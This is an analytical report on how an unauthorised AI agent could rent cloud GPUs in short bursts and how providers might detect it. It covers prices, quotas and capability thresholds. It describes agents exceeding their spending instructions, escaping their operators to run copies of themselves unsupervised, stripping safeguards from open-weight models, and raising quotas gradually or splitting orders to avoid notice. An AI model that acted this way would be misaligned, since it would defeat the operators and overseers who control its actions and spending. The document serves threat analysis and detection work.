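# Short-term cloud computing rentals by AI agents: the threat and its detection

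## How computing power is rented by the hour, and why an AI agent might want it

Cloud computing providers run data centres full of servers and rent them out over the internet. A customer with an account and a means of payment can start using servers within minutes, pay for the time, and hand them back. Most customers are companies and researchers, and until recently a person always placed the order. Now an AI agent can send a provider the same commands that an engineer would. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line until it finishes a task.

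Some people who study how humans might lose control of AI systems worry that an agent with a modest sum of money could rent a large number of AI chips for a day or two, use them to gain some dangerous capability, and release them before the seller noticed. But cloud companies keep detailed records of what they rent out so they can bill for it, and a sudden large rental might stand out in them.

### What a cloud provider sells

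The basic product is the virtual machine. Software divides a physical server into isolated computers, which the provider rents out separately. (Amazon and Google call them "instances".) Customers can usually rent a whole server too. AI work depends mainly on the graphics processor, or GPU, a chip first built for drawing images that also handles the arithmetic of neural networks well. The industry measures usage in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour.

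Renting is attractive because a tenant pays by the hour and avoids the large expense of buying the hardware. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives $270,000 as a typical quote for one server with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A cluster of 1,024 chips needs 128 such servers, which would cost about $35 million, not including the network that joins them or a building to house them.

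Cloud machines can be rented for much less than an hour. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, charges by the second with a one-minute minimum, according to *Amazon EC2 Pricing*. Runpod, a smaller seller, advertises GPU machines that start in under 30 seconds, with per-second billing and no minimum.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* lists seven ways to pay, which differ mainly in how much AWS and the customer each commit to.

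A customer who rents on-demand capacity pays a posted price, makes no commitment and keeps the machine until releasing it. The provider does not guarantee that a machine will be available. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instances provisioning models* describes the supply as "best-effort", so a request fails if no machines are free.

Spot machines are a provider's spare capacity. Google discounts them by up to 91% and may take one back at any moment. AWS gives two minutes' warning, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*, which is only enough time to save some work. A job that writes its progress to disk every few minutes can tolerate these interruptions.

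Customers who reserve capacity give up flexibility for a lower price or a firmer guarantee that the capacity will be available. The classic form at AWS is a commitment of one or three years, which resembles a lease and is no use to a customer who wants to leave within days.

Both companies have since added reservations for short AI jobs, which matter more here. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lets a customer book up to 64 GPU machines for a fixed period, starting between 30 minutes and eight weeks after booking. The customer cannot cancel the reservation. One customer organisation can hold up to 256 machines on a given date. Most of the Nvidia machines on the list have eight GPUs each, so a single block can include up to 512 GPUs and an organisation can hold up to 2,048. AWS puts the machines close together on a fast network, which large training jobs need because the chips constantly exchange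 results.

Google Cloud offers two rough equivalents. With Flex-start, a customer requests machines, waits until some are free, and keeps them for up to seven days, at a discount of up to 53% for the main GPU types. With the second plan, a customer can book up to 80 machines in advance for up to 90 days.

### Who the sellers are

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba. They offer GPUs alongside databases, storage and other computing services for businesses. Patel and Nishball found that hyperscalers charge much more than their specialist competitors.

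Those competitors are the neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. Patel and Nishball named four giants (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) and many newcomers, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any. Not every neocloud relies mainly on short-term rentals. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes two ways to buy, by committed contract or on demand. Most of the company's $5.1 billion in revenue came from committed contracts, which averaged five years.

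Marketplaces match people who have GPUs with people who want to rent them, and own none themselves. The host may be a professional data centre or somebody with a gaming PC. Runpod ran a marketplace alongside its other services. It has stopped taking new hosts, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, though customers can still rent the machines already enrolled. Quality varies widely. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that some users compared renting a single machine on certain marketplaces to Russian roulette, because the drivers, disks or internet connection might be faulty.

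Nanos and colleagues were tracking 209 GPU providers by November 2025, up from 124 in the first such count a year earlier. Each provider has its own sign-up process and keeps its own records. A buyer rejected by one provider can try another, and if a buyer has accounts at five providers, each sees only part of its activity.

### What counts as a burst

A burst rental means renting many processors for hours or a few days and then releasing them. How many counts as "many" depends on what the renter is trying to do, and the cost depends on current prices.

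Businesses routinely rent computing power in short bursts. AWS recommends its short reservations for training runs, experiments and spikes in demand, and for customers who need GPUs "for days or weeks at a time". Patel and Nishball describe venture capital firms that keep clusters for the start-ups they fund and lend out 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods. Anyone trying to detect a dangerous burst therefore has to distinguish it from many harmless ones.

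Burst rentals are easy to confuse with long-term contracts and with stolen computing power. Long-term contracts like CoreWeave's run for years, which gives the seller strong reason to know its customer well. Theft includes cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on machines that somebody else is paying for. A thief may well produce a burst of usage, and records of such thefts are useful evidence about detection, but theft isn't rental because the thief doesn't buy the computing power.

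The third is paying for access to a hosted model, as users of ChatGPT or Claude do. Another company chooses and runs the model, and it can read the customer's requests and refuse them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider. It reserves the term for firms whose customers decide what the hardware does. Those customers can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, load it onto rented GPUs and retrain it to stop it refusing requests, all without going through a model company.

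### Why an agent would want one

An AI agent would usually rent computing power because somebody had given it a job that needs GPUs. Google suggests Flex-start for fine-tuning models, training small ones from scratch and running a model over a large batch of inputs. Engineers can give all of those jobs to agents.

An agent might also rent machines for more worrying reasons. It normally runs on computers controlled by its developer or operator, either of whom can watch it or switch it off. Machines rented in a separate account could let it run without that supervision. If the agent had a copy of its own parameters, it could run itself there. Otherwise, it could run an open-weight model and direct it. It could also use the machines to train a model for something its developer had tried to prevent, or to run hundreds of copies at once on one problem, such as finding flaws in a piece of software.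 The agent need not want computing power for its own sake to do any of this, because more computing power helps with many goals, including goals the agent has misunderstood.

How much computing power an AI agent would need depends on the capability threshold. This is either a stated level at which a system can do something dangerous or a stand-in for that level, such as an amount of computation used in training.

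### Three kinds of agent purchase

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its cloud account and asks it to fine-tune a small model on one machine for no more than $500.

**The agent buys within its instructions.** It rents the machine, does the job and releases the machine, spending $200. Companies are building products for similar purchases. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview of a payment service, built with Coinbase and Stripe, that lets agents pay for online services, web content and other agents' work under spending controls. A press release in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* describes a service from io.net, a GPU seller, that lets an agent find the cheapest suitable GPU, rent it and manage it from start to finish. The company's selling point is that the service avoids lengthy onboarding and procurement.

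**The agent exceeds its instructions on its operator's account.** It works out that 60 machines would give a better result and rents them, or it starts a second job that nobody asked for, and the account's permissions allow either. The provider sees an established customer with a valid card placing a larger order than usual. The operator didn't approve the extra spending and has a reason to complain when the bill arrives.

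**The agent has no accountable operator.** It may have escaped from the people who ran it, or someone may have started it and then abandoned it. It has to find its own money and open its own account, using an identity that is invented, stolen or lent by a willing human. If the purchase succeeds, there may be nobody who would be surprised by the charge.

The term "unauthorised agent" covers both agents that exceed their instructions and agents that have no operator. These need different defences, because an operator's spending cap would stop the 60 machines but not an agent that has no operator.

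### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the threat needs all of these to be true:

1. **The money suffices.** A sum that an agent could plausibly control buys enough GPU-hours to reach some capability threshold.
2. **Capacity is available.** Sellers have that many suitable GPUs free at short notice, and will let a customer of this kind rent them, whatever limits they set on new accounts by default.
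3. **The agent can pass the identity and payment checks**, or can use an account that has already passed them.
4. **The agent is able to make the purchase.** It can find a seller, order the machines, set them up and run the job without a person rescuing it halfway.
5. **The burst ends or escapes notice before anyone acts.**

The conclusion is that an agent could gain a dangerous capability through a brief rental and that nobody would stop it. Price lists, tests of agents, and incident reports provide evidence on each premise separately, but no published study seems to have tested all the premises together.

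All five premises have to hold for the same purchase. A low threshold makes the first premise easy to satisfy, but then the capability may not be very dangerous. With a higher threshold, the agent needs more machines, which cost more, depend on a scarcer kind of capacity and are more noticeable in the seller's records. An agent could spread its order over several marketplaces to look smaller, but machines in different buildings lack the fast network that large training jobs rely on, though this matters much less for running many separate copies of a model. Combining the most favourable evidence for each premise from different scenarios is therefore risky.

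How easily an agent can satisfy each premise also depends on whose account it uses. An agent using its operator's account benefits from that account's standing, so the third premise is easy to satisfy, but the fifth must hold even though the operator may be watching the spending. An agent without an operator faces the full identity checks but has fewer people to hide from afterwards.

The fifth premise depends on detection. It holds if nobody notices the burst, or if somebody notices too late. If a job runs from Friday to Sunday and a person reads the alert on Monday, the alert may help an investigator, but it comes too late to stop the job. Stopping an unauthorised agent in time depends on what the provider's records contain and whether the agent looks any different in them from a start-up with a deadline. It depends just as much on how quickly someone checks the records and whether that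 person has the authority to switch the machines off.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much computation a customer has used and the broad type of job, such as training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code or data. Providers can't learn finer details, such as what data went into a training run, without that access. But Heim and colleagues were writing about frontier AI developers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent with modest funds would run a far smaller job that might finish within days, and methods that can identify a giant training run may not work on it.

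## What a modest sum buys, and which capability thresholds it reaches

Whether a modest sum is enough depends mostly on what the agent wants to do with the GPUs. At least four thresholds are worth pricing separately:

- **training a model from scratch**, which means starting from random numbers and a very large collection of text or other data;
- **fine-tuning an open-weight model**, which means training a finished model a little further so that it behaves differently or gets better at some kind of task;
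- **running copies** of a capable model that somebody else has already trained;
- **completing one large computation** whose answer is valuable in itself, such as breaking an encryption key.

The bills range from about $20 for a small fine-tuning job to about $190 million for a training run at the highest legal threshold. This section uses $10,000 as the modest sum. An individual could borrow that much on credit cards, and it would be a minor item in a mid-sized software company's cloud bill.

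### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The hourly price of an H100 depends on the terms of the rental. Sellers advertise one rate, large customers negotiate another, and spare capacity often sells for less than either.

An index of completed rentals at neoclouds, weighted toward larger rentals, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised on-demand rates that week had a provisional median of $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly because they rest on different data. Still, an agent opening a new account would probably pay close to the advertised rate, and so get about 22% fewer hours for its money than at the index price.

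In early September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, listed H100s at much lower prices, starting at $0.16 an hour. The page shows the lowest offers found and mixes spot, on-demand and reserved rates. Such an offer may cover a single machine, so it is a poor guide to the price of renting a hundred.

| Measure (2026) | H100 | H200 | B200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
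| Lowest listing, early September | $0.16 | $1.00 | $3.06 | GPUTable |
| Ornn's index, 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* |
| Completed neocloud rentals, 16 October | $2.74 | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised rate, 12–18 October | $3.53 | – | – | EconoTimes |
| "Implied" price, 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) |

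The H200 and B200 are newer Nvidia chips. EconoTimes does not name the index behind the November prices, so the jump in the H200's price since September may partly reflect a different measurement method.

Prices rose for part of 2026, which is unusual for ageing hardware. Ornn, which publishes GPU price indexes, recorded a 22% rise for the H100 in the month to 7 September, though the price swung a good deal within that month. 정, writing for a Korean news site, attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips that sent buyers back to the old ones. For the A100, the generation before the H100, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports a 20% rise in the spot price between March and September. The market may have loosened more recently, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. An agent's budget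 could easily buy a fifth more or less from one month to the next, but a swing of that size doesn't move any of the results below across a threshold.

### Turning dollars into operations

Regulators and researchers measure training in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real jobs run well below that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported getting 38% to 43% of the rated speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run job. A hurried job on unfamiliar machines might get a much lower percentage.

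At 40%, one GPU-hour gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The table works this through for three budgets at the transaction price of $2.74.

| Budget | H100-hours | Training operations | GPUs for one day | One eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 365 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 15 | 46 hours |
| $10,000 | 3,650 | 5 × 10²¹ | 152 | 19 days |
| $100,000 | 36,500 | 5 × 10²² | 1,521 | 190 days |

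A renter can use the same number of GPU-hours slowly or quickly. For $10,000, an agent could rent five GPUs for a month, 152 for a day or 3,650 for an hour, assuming a seller has that many free and will rent them to this customer. Renting five GPUs for a month would not normally count as a burst.

A one-hour burst is mostly theoretical, because the agent also pays for the time it takes to start the machines, install software and download the model. A 500-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second and more than an hour at one gigabit a second. A day or a weekend is more realistic.

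Newer chips don't change these totals much. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in having more memory. Nvidia rates the B200 at a little over twice the H100's speed, but at the November prices it cost more than three times as much, so the H100 was the better buy for training on a budget.

### Training a model from scratch

Three legal thresholds use training compute as a stand-in for something that is harder to measure.

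The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" models, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model belongs in that category if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is a proxy for the breadth of a model's abilities, so a harmless model can pass it.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model at 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider may try to rebut the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" using 10²⁶ operations as a proxy for being at the leading edge of the field. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents, and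 those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Time on 2,048 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 69,000 | $190,000 | 34 hours |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 6.9 million | $19 million | 141 days |
| 10²⁶ (California, frontier) | 69 million | $190 million | 3.9 years |

The last column uses 2,048 GPUs because that is the most one organisation can hold through AWS's short reservations. To reach 10²⁵ operations in a week, a renter would need about 41,000 H100s running continuously, and no short rental to an unknown customer is close to that size. But a run of 10²³ operations, the lowest threshold, would fit into a weekend. It would cost $190,000, which is too much for the agent with $10,000, but a small company could easily afford it, as could an agent that had got into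 a small company's account.

$10,000 buys about 5 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model of about 6.6 billion parameters on some 130 billion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed compute budget produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. Under these two assumptions, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations.

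That would be a weak model. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly sixty times as many. Anyone can now download far better models than GPT-3 for free, so an agent would have little reason to train its own general model at this price.

One complication is that training methods keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a result that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²³ about four and a half years later, and its price would fall from $19 million to $190,000 even if GPU rental prices stayed the same. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and only someone who knows the newer methods would get the saving. Still, a fixed compute threshold in a law corresponds to a higher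 level of capability each year.

Narrow models can also matter at much smaller sizes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected a worry that a specialised model might be dangerous at a size where a general one would not be, which is a reason not to treat the large sums in the table as a guarantee of safety. Even 10²³ operations, though, is about nineteen times what $10,000 buys.

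### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Fine-tuning costs far less because someone else has already paid for most of the training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, which it valued at $5.6 million by assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. It then published the parameters, so anyone can download and fine-tune the model without paying for that training.

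Published costs for further training vary greatly with how ambitious the job is. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $19 at the October transaction price. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some sets of competition mathematics questions.

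Removing a model's safeguards has also been cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they undid the safety training of several open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 on a single GPU. Those models are old and weak by current standards. Today's large open-weight models need more memory and so more GPUs, but renting four eight-GPU servers for a day would still cost only about $2,100.

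At the expensive end, DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours, which it priced at $294,000, to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever worked. An agent with $10,000 could afford about 2.5% of this training.

A modest sum can easily pay for changing how a model behaves or improving a skill it already partly has, but not for the long trial-and-error training that companies use to add new abilities. The $19 result doesn't contradict this, because its thousand training examples came from one of Google's Gemini models and the base model had probably already seen a great deal of mathematics. The examples were enough to bring out that knowledge, but they would not have taught a subject from nothing.

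None of this comes near the legal thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a third of that would take about $2 million worth of H100 time. A $200 job is one ten-thousandth of that amount, so anyone watching for large training runs would have no reason to look at it.

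### Running copies of a capable model

To run additional agents, or to run outside its operator's control, an agent needs enough GPU memory to hold a model, but it doesn't need to train anything.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored at 4 bits, or half a byte. It fits on a standard server with eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and 640 in total. At $2.74 per GPU per hour, the server costs about $22 an hour, so the agent could rent it for nearly two days with $1,000 or 19 days with $10,000.

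Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in July 2025, is a real model of this size, with a trillion parameters. A later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, came in a 4-bit format, but parts of it keep higher precision, so the download is nearly 600 gigabytes. On eight H100s, that leaves less than 50 gigabytes for the working memory that each conversation or task needs, which is too little to run many at once. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which would leave ample room. At the September and November prices for the H200, such a server costs $36 to $55 an hour, so $10,000 rents one for between seven and a half and eleven and a half days. A model with two trillion parameters would need about twice the memory and so cost roughly twice as much, which is still affordable.

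One server can do many tasks at once because its chips process requests in batches. Ornn calculated the cost per million output tokens of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on rented GPUs. On an H100, the cost was $0.27 when the hardware was fully busy and $0.64 under more ordinary conditions. On the older A100, it was $0.12 and $0.29, so an agent using A100s could get more than twice as much output per dollar.

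A copy of gpt-oss-120b that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, which cost $2.76 at the ordinary H100 rate. For $10,000, the agent could run roughly 3,600 copies for one day, or ten for a year. Both figures are on the high side, because agents read much more than they write and long inputs take up GPU time. The model is also fairly small. It uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, while Kimi K2 uses 32 billion. For a model the size of Kimi K2, a few hundred copies for a day is a safer guess.

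How dangerous it is for an agent to run a few hundred copies of a model depends heavily on which model it can get, and only secondarily on how many GPUs it rents. The copies are no smarter than one, but they help with problems where repeated attempts make success more likely and a success is easy to recognise. Looking for flaws in software is one such problem, because each copy can examine a different file and a test can often confirm whether a flaw is real. Extra copies help much less when they would all get stuck at the same step.

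Running separate copies also suits a short rental better than training does, because the copies don't need a fast network between them and the agent would lose little if a provider took back a spot machine.

### Completing one large computation

Some computations produce an answer that stays useful after the GPU rental ends. Code-breaking is the clearest case, and a record from September 2026 shows how much computing power it can take.

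The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, rests on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Cryptographers measure progress against a published list of challenge numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to factor one with 270 digits, or 896 bits, on 19 September. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The factorization was the second record in 16 days.

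The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* puts the work at about 30 GPU-years, spread over ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs. That is about 263,000 GPU-hours, or an average of some 1,100 GPUs running at a time. Renting H100s for that many hours at $2.74 an hour would have cost about $720,000, though this is a rough conversion because the site does not give the type of GPU. Weis did not have to pay market rates because he used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). At the H100 price, an agent with $10,000 could rent about 1.4% of the GPU time needed.

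The cost of factoring climbs steeply with the size of the number:

| Size of number | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits (the record earlier in September) | 118,000 | $320,000 |
| 896 bits | 263,000 | $720,000 |
| 1,024 bits (estimate) | 7.9 million | $22 million |

The last row uses the estimate in *Is RSA broken?* that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys. The current standard is 2,048 bits, which by the site's estimate would take about 35 billion times the work of the September record. No amount of rented hardware could break a key that long with known methods.

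Shorter keys can be broken in a burst rental. In 2015, *Factoring as a Service* (Valenta et al.) showed that anybody could factor a 512-bit number in about four hours on rented Amazon machines for $75, and found that keys of this length were still in use on the internet. The renter could keep the recovered secret after the rental ended. The attack worked because the targets were badly out of date.

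For this threshold, $10,000 does not buy enough computing to break anything valuable protected by well-maintained encryption. Better methods could bring more targets within that budget even if GPU prices stay the same. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor the keys themselves. The $22 million in the table is therefore probably already too high. An agent that can improve the software needs less hardware, so a price based on last year's methods will overstate the difficulty of the attack.

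A factoring computation like this would not trigger any of the legal thresholds, because they count only the operations used to train a model.

### What the money doesn't buy

The calculations above cover only the price of GPU time. A sceptic can fairly object that GPU time is useless without data to train on, the skill to set up the job, time for it to run, and access to the parameters of a good model. Large AI companies employ many specialists to keep training runs going, and their data takes years to collect and clean. On this view, an agent with $10,000 of GPU time but none of these other resources could do little with it.

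The objection is very strong against training from scratch. For a run of 10²³ operations, even an agent with $190,000 would need about a trillion tokens of decent text, and its code would have to work on hundreds of servers the first time. A mistake that stops the job for six hours uses up about a sixth of a 34-hour rental.

It is much weaker against the two uses that start from an open-weight model. The model's developer has already supplied the data, the skill and the months of computation, and the download contains the result. Fine-tuning still needs examples, but a thousand were enough for Muennighoff and colleagues, and a capable agent could write some of its own. Running the model needs even less, because free, documented software for serving large models already exists.

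Skill is also a different obstacle for an AI agent than for a human customer. The 896-bit record relied on specialised software engineering, and an AI model did part of it. But Weis directed the work, and he had Anthropic's hardware. The record therefore shows that AI can supply expertise that used to be scarce, but not whether an agent could do the whole job alone.

Doubling the number of GPUs doesn't always halve the time a job takes. In training, each update to the model depends on the one before. Factoring starts with a long stage that splits easily among separate machines, but the linear algebra that follows requires them to exchange data constantly. Separate copies of a model can run in parallel without this limit, though each copy still has to work through a long task one step at a time.

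The remaining limit is the quality of the model. Ornn compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the best closed models scored higher than any open one in the sample. If only the leading closed models have a dangerous capability, an agent can't download a model that has it, however much it spends on GPUs. Once developers release open-weight models with that capability, using it costs only as much as a server. The threshold therefore depends on which models AI companies publish, and it can drop on the day of a release.

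An agent built on a closed model might also have obtained a copy of its own parameters, if the developer's security had already failed. It would then need no download or training run. A server to run the copy would cost tens of dollars an hour, or perhaps a few hundred if the model were several times larger than Kimi K2.

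## Quotas and scarcity: whether the capacity can be had at short notice

A customer with $10,000 may not be able to rent 3,650 GPU-hours at short notice. The large providers set a quota, which limits how much each account may run at once. A customer with enough quota may still find that every suitable machine is taken. Either problem makes the order fail. The provider can raise a quota in minutes if it trusts the customer, but a shortage of machines lasts until other customers release some.

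### From a new account to a running GPU

Suppose an agent has just opened an AWS account and orders a server with eight H100s. AWS checks the order against the account's limit for that family of machines in that region (a geographic area where AWS has data centres). AWS measures this limit in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of an ordinary processor, even for GPU servers. The eight-H100 server has 192 vCPUs.

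A new AWS account's default limit for GPU machines is zero, so the order fails. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in AWS's edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default of zero for both the P family, which includes the H100 machines, and the G family, which has smaller GPUs. The default for ordinary machines is five vCPUs, enough for a small website. AWS Fundamentals, an independent site, shows the same defaults in its copy of Amazon's quota list. AWS warns that a new or little-used account may start below the published defaults.

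Switching to another way of paying doesn't avoid the problem. Spot machines have their own limits, according to AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*, and AWS Fundamentals lists a Spot quota of zero for the P family too. It also lists zero for the number of Capacity Blocks, Amazon's short advance reservations, that an account may hold for H100s and newer chips. A new customer therefore starts far below the maximum of 256 machines that one organisation can reserve.

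Google sets its quotas in numbers of GPUs. A customer needs quota for the specific GPU model in the specific region, plus a global quota that covers all GPU types. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* lists no standard quota for the H200, B200 and newer Nvidia chips. These require either "committed" quota or "preemptible" quota (Google's older word for spot). The page gives no starting number for GPUs, but customers have reported that theirs was zero. One of them, in *Unable to increase GPU quota*, wanted a single GPU to fine-tune a speech model and found that the request form would accept only a value "between 0 and 0".

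Microsoft Azure applies two limits to each order, one on cores in that family of machines and one on all the cores an account uses in the region. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, the regional limit starts at 20 cores for pay-as-you-go accounts and 350 for large companies on an Enterprise Agreement. Azure's eight-H100 server has 96 cores, so a pay-as-you-go account cannot rent one under its starting limit. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* explains that the GPU quota in Azure's machine-learning service starts at zero, regardless of the account's total core limit. Microsoft does not raise limits for free trials. A customer's subscription type can also make a machine unavailable in a given region, even when the customer has quota for it.

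Azure's quota rules may let a new customer rent a server with eight H100s without requesting an increase. Azure's machine-learning service has a separate limit for low-priority machines, which work much like spot machines. This limit covers all machine families together and starts at 100 to 3,000 cores, depending on the subscription. Even 100 cores would be enough for one eight-H100 server. Whether a new customer could actually start one depends on the subscription's restrictions and on whether Azure has one to spare.

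### How the limit goes up

Amazon and Google both raise quotas automatically as an account's usage grows. But an account with a GPU limit of zero has no GPU usage to grow, so the customer normally has to request the first increase.

AWS usually approves small quota increases automatically, according to its *Requesting a quota increase*. Larger requests go to support staff, who may approve them in full, in part or not at all. An increase can take a couple of days to arrive, and each region needs a separate request. Microsoft usually answers requests for spot quota within a few minutes and offers help from a support engineer if it refuses. Requests to unlock a restricted zone take longer, because Azure engineers review each one by hand and promise no date.

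Software can file requests for higher quotas without a person involved on the customer's side. AWS and Microsoft both accept these requests by command line, and AWS also has an optional mode that files one whenever usage passes a set threshold.

The providers don't publish a formula for deciding quota requests. Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* lists some criteria, including the customer's previous usage and history, past penalties for abuse, and what most legitimate customers use. When Brian (2019) complained on a Google mailing list about a refusal, a support employee blamed his lack of usage history and a shortage of the GPU he wanted. Account age matters at Amazon, at least at the start. The published criteria don't include having a paid support plan, and Amazon doesn't prioritize quota requests.

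Some customers who can pay and prove their identity still can't get GPUs. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a student who had a paid account and had passed an identity check but couldn't get one T4, a small GPU from 2018. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend reported automatic refusals despite a long billing history, and Google's sales team declined to help because the project was personal. People who get GPUs without trouble rarely write forum posts about it, so these cases don't show how common refusals are. But they suggest that an agent with a new account and a working payment card shouldn't count on getting even one GPU from Google, let alone 150.

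An agent could raise its quota gradually by spending a little each week on ordinary machines, asking for a few GPUs, and asking for more once it had used those. I expect this would work fairly often, but it takes weeks, so the agent would have to plan the burst well in advance.

### Neoclouds and marketplaces

Hyperscalers usually bill after use. A new customer who ran 150 H100s for a day and then vanished would leave an unpaid bill of about $10,000, so the provider has good reason to start every new customer with a quota of zero. A seller that takes payment in advance doesn't carry that risk and can set looser limits.

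In 2025, Runpod customers loaded credit before renting, and a new account could spend up to $80 an hour until support staff raised the limit. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that covers 29 H100s, enough for three full servers. Runpod's self-service clusters went up to 64 linked GPUs. When Lambda launched its self-service clusters in 2024, they went up to 512 H100s, but the minimum rental was two weeks. An agent that wanted 152 H100s for one day would have had to pay for the full two weeks, about $140,000 at the same hourly price.

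Terms like these change often, and many sellers don't publish them. GPUTable compares the prices of some 40 providers, but not how much capacity each will rent to a new customer. In general, one server seems easy to get from these sellers, while a large linked cluster usually involves a minimum term or a conversation with a salesperson.

### When the machines run out

Quota is permission to request a machine, but Google and Microsoft both warn that it doesn't guarantee one will be available. In *Failing to create VM instance with GPU*, zakaria47fs had quota for one GPU but found no machine free after trying different zones at different times.

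Large orders are more likely than small ones to fail for lack of available capacity. Microsoft's quota guide describes orders with so many conditions that Azure can't find anything to match, and advises removing the conditions one at a time. The machines in a training cluster must be of the same type, close together, on a fast network and free at the same moment. Some jobs need only the first of these conditions, and would run just as well on nineteen separate servers in nineteen places.

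Most of the evidence on GPU scarcity in 2026 is about prices. Nebius charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 in May and $4.50 from October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Nebius's managers said they could already sell all of the company's 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. At $4.50, $10,000 buys about 2,200 GPU-hours, or 93 GPUs for a day instead of 152.

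That suggests a tight market, but the reports of unsold servers and falling rents later in the year suggest the opposite. Scott also notes that the new rates apply to a fairly small part of Nebius's business. The number that matters here is how often an on-demand order for 20 servers fails, which can't be inferred from the prices or the contracts. A seller that can fill its data centres with contracts lasting years has little reason to keep hundreds of GPUs idle for on-demand customers, so a large order at short notice probably fails often even when small ones succeed.

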